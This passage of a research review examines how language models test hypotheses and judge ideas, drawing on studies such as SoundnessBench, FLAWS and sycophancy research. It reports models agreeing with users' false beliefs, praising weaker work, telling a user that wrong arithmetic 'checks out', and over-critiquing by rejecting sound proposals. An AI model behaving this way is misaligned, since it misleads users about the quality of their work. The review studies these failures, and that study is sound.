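The pattern also appeared within individual models, so it does not only reflect better models making more negative tests. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost. The researchers fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, and its coefficients imply that an average language model would win about 88% of games if it made only negative tests and 10% if it made only positive ones. These figures don't prove that negative tests cause wins, since a hard game could make a model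 both more likely to lose and less able to think of a good negative test.

To check that their design worked, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare every guess with the hidden category. For almost all the models, the guess was too narrow on more than half the turns, so negative tests were usually the right choice. Even so, the share of tests that refuted a wrong guess ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

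Negative tests were not enough if the model was testing the wrong kind of hypothesis. A player can refute one spelling rule after another without getting closer to a rule about meaning, such as "animal". In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter.

The study has a weakness that the number games did not have, because each model also acted as its own referee. In separate sessions, it gave the answers about the hidden category and decided whether its own tests were meant to confirm or refute. A human checked a sample of the answers about the category. Most referees were right 85% to 95% of the time, and their errors had no clear effect on success. But this check did not cover the labels for positive and negative tests, on which the main correlation depends.

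### What agents do with evidence they already have

A good test helps only if the model uses the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents, models that repeatedly use software tools and read the results. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly involved following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to identify dissolved metals by adding chemicals, or work out a hidden circuit from measurements.

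The researchers then analysed a sample of traces, the written records of what an agent thought, did and observed. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. In 53%, the agent stated a hypothesis it never tested. Only 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

In one trace of such a failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected that it was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the signal that an isopropyl ester should produce. Part of the simulated signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding part of the real signal came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong. Given the Duhem–Quine problem, blaming the simulation could have been legitimate, but the agent did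 nothing to check it.

The percentages are harder to interpret than this example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, including its own. It marked items such as hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements, then linked them, for instance connecting a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. Evidence counted as "ignored" if Sonnet drew no link from it to anything later. Sonnet was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, so an agent may have used some of the evidence counted as ignored. Sonnet also worked through each trace in windows of 20 messages, and could easily have missed links between messages further apart.

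The labelling rules treat everything that a tool returns as evidence, apparently even a routine message that a file has been saved. One unused item is enough to put a whole trace among the 68%. This may help explain why the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses (60%). It may also explain the odd position of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used more tools than the other models and performed best:

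| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at least one piece of evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 26% figure also needs careful reading because it includes runs in which the agent's first hypothesis was correct and there was nothing to revise. The share of traces with an unresolved contradiction, about a quarter for two of the models, is better evidence of poor reasoning. One passage in the paper's appendix also conflicts with these figures, putting belief revision at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

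Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with the labelling model 95.7% of the time. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but since they accepted nearly every label, they would often have agreed by chance. The usual statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect, though an alternative designed for such lopsided data gave 0.853. The experts also seem to have judged only the links that the model had drawn, so their review would not reveal links it had missed, and the 68% figure depends on which links are absent.

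Even perfect labels would describe only what an agent wrote. An agent might use a measurement to choose its next step without mentioning it, or mention one that played no part in its choice. A more direct check would be to reverse the evidence and see whether the answer changes. The traces show that agents sometimes write down a contradiction and continue anyway, but the traces are a poor way to estimate how much evidence agents ignore.

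Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and passes on its requests. They attribute 41% of the explained variation in success to the models' reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the problem. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, and neither resembled the instructions that helped in the number games.

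### Older models, newer scores

Developers have since superseded many of the models in these three studies.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Jhaveri and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 24B, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 |
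| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B |

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with GPT-6.2, Google has moved from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4, and DeepSeek has moved from V3.1 to V4.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is far ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

No known study has tested the newest models on Wason's game, but they have taken another test of discovering hidden rules. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. A player has to act, watch what happens, and work out both the goal and how the environment behaves. Humans can solve all the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1% when the test was released in March 2026. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 98%.

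The top scores depend on how the test lets a model use its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

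A model that stuck to its first guess would probably score far below either result. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. The older models' poor results are therefore weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

But high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that models now seek out evidence against their hypotheses. The scores don't separate positive tests from negative ones, and a player in these environments may do well with mostly positive tests. Suppose a player wrongly believes that every key opens every door. This belief is too broad, and the player will discover that just by trying to make progress, when a wrong key fails to open a door. But in Wason's game, a player whose guess is too narrow can run positive tests forever without discovering the mistake.

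### When nobody answers yes or no

In all these games, the hidden rule is definite, and the player gets an answer to each test within moments and with little effort. A conversation about a new idea usually lacks these advantages. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between fields of research. In mathematics, proof-checking software can accept a proof or locate an error within seconds. In the search for new materials, by contrast, trying to make a substance can take months, and researchers have to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

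The manager's question about the four-day week is of the slower kind. A chatbot might propose a good test, such as comparing teams that make many errors with teams that make few. It might then supply the result itself, writing that output would probably fall in the careful teams. That result is only a prediction from the model that proposed the test, because nobody has run it. The models in the category games could check their own answers because they could already tell whether a wasp is an animal, but a chatbot has no comparable way to tell what this team would produce in four days.

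The games also involve no user: the model tests its own hypothesis, and nobody is disappointed when it fails. A model might test a user's idea less severely than its own because it tends to side with the user, or more severely because it hasn't committed to the idea. These experiments can't show which is true.

Because the researchers in these experiments know the right answer, they can work out which tests could have exposed a wrong guess and count how often a model chose one. This is impossible when nobody knows whether the user's idea is sound. The failures are also easier to explain. Neither a desire to please someone nor a lack of chances to find the error can explain why GPT-4o spent 45 turns on a wrong guess.

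Success in a game is weaker evidence of how a model will handle a user's idea. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models samples of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the six, although both had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. The work samples did not measure hypothesis testing either. But a model that quickly abandons a wrong guess when a door in a game stays shut may still defend the four-day week for an entire conversation, because the manager's messages need not show as clearly that the model is wrong.

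## Can models tell flawed ideas from sound ones?

Researchers need ideas of known quality to measure how well a model judges them. Some collect real proposals that experts have rated, and others take good work and add a flaw to it. Either way, they can estimate the share of sound ideas (s) and the share of flawed ideas (u) that survive the model's criticism.

### A thousand research plans

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, came closest to the situation of a user asking whether a plan is any good. They had 12 models judge 1,099 machine learning research proposals. To create the proposals, they started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its novelty and presentation. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed and had scored soundness clearly high or low. A model then extracted each paper's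 hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results.

This produced 641 proposals labelled sound and 458 labelled flawed. One of the flawed proposals was for an unusual neural network component, with the prediction that it would be good at generating images. The only planned test of that prediction was to compare some generated pictures of handwritten digits by eye.

The standard prompt required a detailed justification followed by a verdict. With this prompt, the models on average approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the flawed ones. A harsher prompt instructed the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly rigorous. This reduced approvals of flawed proposals to 19.9%, but approvals of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%.

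Ho and colleagues don't report likelihood ratios, but the ratios can be calculated from their averages. With the standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of sound proposals and 74.0% of flawed ones, so approval has a ratio of 1.24 in favour of the proposal being sound. They rejected 26.0% of flawed proposals and 8.2% of sound ones, so rejection has a ratio of 3.2 in favour of a flaw. With the harsh prompt, the ratios are 1.82 for approval and 1.26 for rejection.

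The first two columns of figures in the table come from the study. The rest are calculated from them, for a user who starts 50% confident that a proposal is sound.

| Critic and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Gap in points | Confidence after approval | Confidence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 | 55% | 24% |
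| Average of 12 models, harsh | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 | 65% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 | 68% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, harsh | 0% | 0% | 0 | Approval never happened | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 | 58% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harsh | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 | 70% | 32% |

The gap between the two approval rates measures how well a critic separates sound proposals from flawed ones. It would be 100 points for a perfect critic and zero for one that decided at random. The harsh prompt made the models much more likely to reject proposals, but on average it barely changed the gap.

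The prompt did change which verdict was informative. With the standard prompt, a model approves so readily that its approval means little, but its occasional rejection is a useful sign of a flaw. With the harsh prompt, it rejects by default, so only its approval is informative, as modest evidence that the proposal is sound.

The harsh prompt widened the gap for seven models and narrowed it for five. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 with the standard prompt, but with the harsh one it rejected all 1,099 proposals, so its rejection of an idea was no evidence of a flaw. This is an extreme case of over-critique, and an instruction to be strict was enough to cause it, without the stored notes that triggered over-critique in Opus 4.7.

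Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, appears to have improved with the harsh prompt, but only when judged by the original labels. By those labels, it turned down many more flawed proposals and still recognised two thirds of the sound ones. On a smaller set of proposals that experts relabelled, its gap was 35.4 points with the standard prompt and 35.6 with the harsh one, so there it also became stricter without getting better at telling the proposals apart.

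Ho and colleagues also tried some crude rules that ignore what a proposal means. A rule based only on length approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the flawed ones. That gap of 21.8 points is slightly larger than the average model's, even though the models gave detailed justifications. But the rule had an advantage, because the researchers set its cut-off using the average lengths of the sound and flawed proposals, which the models didn't know.

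Giving the critic access to earlier research didn't fix the problem. One system looked up related papers and scored each method in a proposal, but it approved nearly everything at its ordinary thresholds. With the threshold raised to 8 out of 10, it still approved 65.7% of the flawed proposals it could assess, and 73.3% of the sound ones.

### Who decides what is sound?

The labels are the weakest part of the study, because the conference's reviewers had read finished papers. A low score may therefore reflect disappointing results or careless execution that nobody could have foreseen from the plan. To address this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals using the same information the models had. By these new labels, the models still wrongly approved 64.8% of flawed proposals with the standard prompt, and recognised 91.1% of sound ones.

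The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the reviewers having seen the results. But the experts and the conference's reviewers often disagreed. The study doesn't report counts, but its percentages imply that the two groups reached different verdicts on 67 of the 327 proposals. The experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had rated as sound.

The same counts provide a rough human baseline. The experts approved 58% of the proposals that the reviewers had rated as sound and 8% of those they had rated as flawed, a gap of 50 points. With the standard prompt, the models' average gap on these 327 proposals was 18 points, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 38. Ho and colleagues warn that their expert judgements don't establish how well people can do this task. Only one expert judged each proposal, and experts and reviewers from the same field may agree partly because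 they share its habits. Still, the experts had no more information than the models did, and their approval was much better evidence that a proposal was sound.

Faulty labels might also explain the harsh prompt's results, if the models rejected "sound" proposals for real flaws that reviewers had missed. To check, the researchers looked at proposals from papers that the conference had selected for a talk or other distinction. The models rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

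### Obvious flaws and subtle ones

Planting a flaw avoids much of the argument about labels, because the researcher knows what is wrong. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and swapped the names of the datasets and measures for ones from another field, as if someone planned to test a speech recogniser on photographs. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions.

The model's verdicts therefore depended on what the plans said, and getting its approval is a severe test for this kind of mismatch. It is a much weaker test for the flaws that occur in real proposals, since GPT-5.4 approved 35.4% of the flawed ones. A user who checks a chatbot by inserting an absurd mistake may end up trusting it too much.

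Some of the models' explanations show how they came to approve a flawed plan. One proposal described a system that would learn from sound and video together but need only one of them when used, which was supposed to make it cheaper to run. The plan listed measures of accuracy but none of running cost. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and approved the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover running costs implicitly. A user might take GPT-5.4's approval more seriously because it came with a good objection, even though the objection had not changed the verdict.

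### Errors planted in finished papers

Other researchers have planted errors in complete papers, which give a critic more to read but also more chances to notice an inconsistency. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into papers accepted by ICML, another machine-learning conference. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's main claims. The researchers discarded any error that the same model could find again after planting it, leaving 713 papers with one planted error each.

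They then asked five models to list up to ten passages containing errors, with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of papers but ranking it first in only 9.0%. It usually listed about nine passages, so even when it found the error, the reader still had to work out which passage contained it.

Xi and colleagues asked directly for errors because earlier work suggested that this helps. They describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to spot flaws in 13 papers when Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah told it to review them, but did better when they told it to look for errors. A review also has to summarise the paper, praise it, judge its novelty and comment on the writing, so the reviewer can easily miss an error.

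Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviews respond to broken logic. They used a model to insert faulty reasoning into 133 published papers on artificial intelligence and language processing, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim, adding a conclusion that no experiment supported, or changing a result so that it contradicted the text. In one case, a claim to outperform text-only baselines and earlier speech methods became a claim to outperform all existing models. They also made harmless versions with British instead of American spelling, small typing mistakes or a different layout.

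A reviewing system that tests logic should become more critical when the logic is broken, and its reviews should change less when only the spelling is changed. The researchers compared how often each review discussed soundness, how positive its comments were and what score it gave. On all three measures, none of the systems responded significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits.

To check that their method could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych included an artificial reviewer set up to mention each planted flaw and lower its score. This reviewer showed a significant difference on every measure, so the test could have come out the other way.

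This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of performative falsification. By these measures, the systems wrote much the same criticism whether or not the reasoning was sound. However, a few reviews may have caught the error without changing the averages much, and human checkers thought only 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. The models tested are also old, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest.

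Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, took 115 papers from this dataset, each with one planted error, and checked whether each system's review mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. Their own system found the most errors, 27%. The next best found 21%, although it ran on a model about 50 times as large, and the worst found 2%.

ProReviewer keeps a log as it reads a paper. It records the paper's claims, labels each as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and updates the labels as it reaches the evidence. Every weakness in its final review must refer to entries in the log. This makes it harder for the system to accept a claim in the introduction without checking it against the results. It still missed nearly three quarters of the errors, especially inconsistent numbers and claims that reversed cause and effect. It had logged some of the missed errors but left them out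 of the review, so those misses happened when it selected what to report.

How well a model finds flaws also depends on the kind of error. Dycke and Gurevych point out that a mistake in a standard formula mostly tests a model's memory, because the model has seen the correct formula many times. To notice that a conclusion goes beyond the results, a model has to connect different parts of the paper. They suggest this is why an earlier study reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of errors, while their own test found no significant response from that model.

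*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports higher figures in a different field, psychology. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and the worst system caught 30. Running the same model again found no new errors, but all the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that either was missing. People describing their own ideas also leave things out. If the manager never mentions that her team answers urgent calls five days a week, a chatbot may examine every sentence of her plan for a four-day week and still miss its main flaw.

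GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to catch those 71 errors. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), two systems that report only their five to ten most important comments caught fewer planted errors, but they weren't meant to catch every one.

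FLAWS, ProReviewer and Litvak all measured how often a critic finds an error that is there, but not how often it would claim to find the same kind of error in the unaltered paper. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates. GPT-5.4 with the harsh prompt would have scored 100% on any test that counted only the flawed proposals it rejected.

### Against human reviewers

Human reviewers also miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. A detection rate of 27% is much higher than 1 in 79, though the comparison is rough because the errors were different.

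Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human and automatic reviewers on the same papers, using real flaws instead of planted ones. They collected every flaw that human or automatic reviews had reported in 600 recent conference papers. A model checked each flaw against the paper, discarded the invalid ones, merged duplicates and labelled the rest as critical or minor. The researchers then calculated what share of this pool each reviewer had found.

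A system called Reviewer2 found 64.4% of the critical flaws, while human reviews found 31.1% on average. The other four systems in the main comparison found between 20% and 35%. An elaborate system wasn't necessary, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 68.5% with a single prompt on a subset of 60 papers.

Scoring against a pool of this kind favors long lists. The pool contains only the flaws that somebody noticed, so a system that raises many valid points adds them to the pool and is then credited with finding them. A human reviewer who names only the two problems that should decide whether the paper is accepted will score badly compared with a system that names those two and ten others.

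The checking model rejected as invalid about 3.6% of the flaws that Reviewer2 reported and 16.2% of those from the least accurate system. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues describe both figures as lower bounds because the checker tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones. A criticism such as "The experiments could cover more datasets" would probably pass, since it is true of almost any paper.

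Reviewer2 did well on PRISM but badly in Dycke and Gurevych's test, which used a version built on an old model. The gap is partly explained by what the two tests measure. PRISM measures how many true criticisms a reviewer makes, but every paper has flaws, and a system can list plenty of them whether or not the paper's central reasoning holds. Dycke and Gurevych measured whether a reviewer's criticism changes when the paper gets worse, which matters more to a user who wants to know whether her idea is sound.

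PRISM contains one comparison of that second kind. Human reviewers found a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points. None of the five automatic systems showed a significant difference. But this comparison favours people, because the human reviews had influenced the conferences' decisions. Some of the human reviewers had probably used a chatbot.

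### Newer models

No known study has repeated SoundnessBench with models released in the second half of 2026, but two other studies suggest that models have improved considerably. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans of about 1,050 words from published machine-learning papers and introduced a flaw into each by changing a few words, typically only 2% of the plan. A model saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

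Claude Opus 4.6, which was also included in SoundnessBench, scored about 43%. The newer Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Fable 5 scored 79.6%, excluding pairs it declined to judge. The researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models already got right, which would lower the score of any model on that panel, so the real improvement may be smaller. But human checkers found only about 86% of the pairs valid, so the newest models may be closer to the best achievable score than they seem.

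The order of the two plans still affected the answers. One model judged a plan that left certain failures out of its results. It called the omission a red flag when the original plan came first, but praised it for dealing with the problem perfectly when the original came second. As in Spee's witch trials, either argument might have sounded reasonable on its own.

When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, 92% of its explanations for the correct choice identified the planted flaw, yet it preferred the flawed version when the order changed. Other errors came from treating detail as a sign of rigour, or common practice as a sign of validity. A plan that spelled out a mistaken step could beat one that left the same step unspecified.

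Choosing the better of two plans is easier than judging one alone, because the task guarantees that one of them is worse. A user with a new idea seldom has a corrected version to compare it with. Even Opus 5's score doesn't measure how often the model would approve a flawed plan presented alone.

*MedPhysBench* (2026) did test single items, half of them correct and half with a planted error, but they were calculations in medical physics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each caught at least 96.7% of the errors, most of which were large, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct results. A model at those limits is about 24 times as likely to flag a wrong result as a correct one, a likelihood ratio far higher than any in SoundnessBench. If the manager's case for a four-day week contains a wrong sum, a current model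 will very probably find it.

Even a critic this good can mislead someone who doesn't consider how common errors are. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, and a critic caught 96.7% of the errors but also flagged 4% of correct results, only about 20% of the calculations it flagged would be wrong. For the seven weaker models in the study, the figure would be at most 9%.

New plans and theories are usually the opposite case, because many of them are flawed. Suppose four in five of the plans people bring to a chatbot have a serious flaw, and the chatbot behaves like the average model in SoundnessBench with the standard prompt. Then 76% of the plans it approves would still be flawed.

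## Why do models criticise without testing?

Models approve flawed ideas, condemn sound ones, and sometimes write much the same criticism of both, but those results don't explain why. A model might give the user the response she seems to want, because of how she asked or because training rewarded agreement. It might never do the checks its criticism describes, or it might lack the knowledge to find the flaw. The remedy depends on the cause. The manager could reword her request if the wording is the problem, but that won't help if the chatbot lacks knowledge of how software teams measure errors.

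### Criticism that follows the request

If a model fits its criticism to the request, it should judge the same work differently once it learns what kind of feedback the user likes. *The Memory Trap* tested this with five Claude models. The researchers wrote ten messages asking for empathy and ten asking for rigour. In the empathy messages, someone who had lost, say, a pet or a job asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurt. In the rigour messages, someone had, say, failed an exam after getting feedback that left errors uncorrected, and was tired of reassurance.

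When replying, each model had a memory tool and a neutral reminder to keep a note about the user. In a new session, the researchers placed one of the model's own notes before a task unrelated to the lost pet or the failed exam, such as assessing a maths solution, an argument or a poem that the user had supposedly written.

The table gives some of the largest and some of the smaller effects.

| Note | What the model did | Model | Without a note | With notes |
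|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Asserted a flaw in a sound argument | Sonnet 5 | At most 4% | 64.5% |
| Rigour | Asserted a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60.5% |
| Rigour | Preferred the user's poem when it was the stronger one | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |
| Empathy | Preferred the user's poem when it was the weaker one | Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| Empathy | Missed an error in the user's maths | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
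| Empathy | Missed a fallacy in the user's argument | Fable 5 | 18.7% | 24.2% |

With rigour notes, all five models claimed far more often that sound arguments had flaws, and they gave strong olympiad proofs lower grades. With empathy notes, all five chose the user's weaker poem more often, and four missed significantly more maths errors.

In one maths task, the user had calculated the chance of drawing two face cards from a deck and simplified 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. Without a note, Opus 4.7 missed the mistake in two of ten attempts. It missed it with nine of the ten notes from requests for kindness, and one reply told the user that the arithmetic "checks out".

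This is strong evidence that the notes caused the change, because the model, the work and the instructions were otherwise the same. The two kinds of note also pushed the verdicts in opposite directions, so extra text alone can't explain the results. For the poems and proofs, the model had to answer with a letter or a fixed grade, so no other model had to interpret its answers.

After a request for rigour, an objection from one of these models is poor evidence of a flaw. Suppose Sonnet 5 flagged every flawed argument and 64.5% of the sound ones. A flag would be only about 1.6 times as likely for a flawed argument as for a sound one, so someone who began 50% confident that an argument was sound should still be 39% confident after seeing it flagged. The main comparisons tested rigour notes on good work, so they don't show whether the notes helped models catch real flaws.

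The test used only 40 sound arguments, and two models, rather than human graders, confirmed that they were sound. Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each review claimed a flaw, and it may sometimes have mistaken a harsher tone for such a claim. The effect may also be weaker in other model families. GPT-5.6 became only slightly more critical with rigour notes, although empathy notes raised its preference for the user's weaker poem from 65% to 93%.

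Most of the notes were close to instructions. Between 90% and 100% of each model's rigour notes contained a rule for judging the user's work, such as "Prioritize finding what's wrong over acknowledging what's right." A student who asked for strict marking once may well want it again, but she didn't ask the model to find flaws that weren't there. Similarly, a strict prompt led GPT-5.4 to reject every research proposal it was given.

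### What the ratings reward

The notes experiment doesn't explain why a model would put the user's wishes ahead of the quality of her work. A common explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters partly reward agreement. The best-known case for this is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used models that are now obsolete. The researchers asked five assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

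"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human ratings could have taught models to agree with users. It used 15,000 pairs of responses in which people had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well the response matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. People also favoured truthful responses, so when a user is wrong, ratings give models an incentive to correct the user as well as an incentive to agree.

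Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception and others that corrected it. The reward model scored the false response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions, the false response scored higher 45% of the time.

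Human raters also preferred the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging somebody else's belief, so they weren't protecting their own opinions. But they couldn't look anything up, and a persuasive falsehood can be hard to tell from the truth. Raters comparing two critiques of an unfamiliar plan may have the same difficulty and reward the one that sounds more thorough.

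Training on these scores had mixed effects. As Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed, its feedback became more biased towards what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But the model was already sycophantic before this training began. Yang and colleagues later found the same with other models. When the researchers instead generated up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

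Later evidence also suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than the simple explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguished justified from unjustified agreement in three sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but in all three sets the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

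Some of the preference for agreeable responses is harmless, because in those cases the user was right. The sets of ratings differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project that studied the differing values of people in five countries, favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. What a model learns from ratings therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to judge.

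Developers also use models as raters, and an instruction to such a rater can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rules that promoted one of 20 values, or on rules that promoted its opposite. On average, models trained to promote a value wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to promote its opposite. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce it. For randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions.

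### Less praise, same agreement

A developer could train a model to flatter less without making it less likely to agree. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that models represent agreement and praise separately. They used easy questions, such as 18 − 12, which the models answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise such as "You are brilliant".

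A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. To find the direction associated with a behaviour, the researchers subtracted one average from another:

direction = average list with the behaviour − average list without it

Cosine similarity measures how closely these directions align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout.

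The researchers then added these directions to the models' internal numbers. Adding the direction for false agreement made the models agree with more false claims but had little effect on praise or on agreement with true claims. Adding the direction for praise made them praise more but had little effect on agreement.

The study didn't examine criticism of plans, and most of its questions were far simpler than anything a manager would ask. But if the same separation holds there, a chatbot that has stopped complimenting her may accept her figures as readily as before, so a stern tone wouldn't show that it had checked them.

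### What the model has learned about the user

Many chatbots store information about their users, which can make the chatbots more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

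Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its responses when it had no information about the user. Adding a memory profile, which summarised one student's conversations, raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations contained more information than the profile but had much smaller effects on the first three models (12, 2 and 4 points). Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than what the model knows about the user. If so, the added sycophancy is partly another case of the model following a request.

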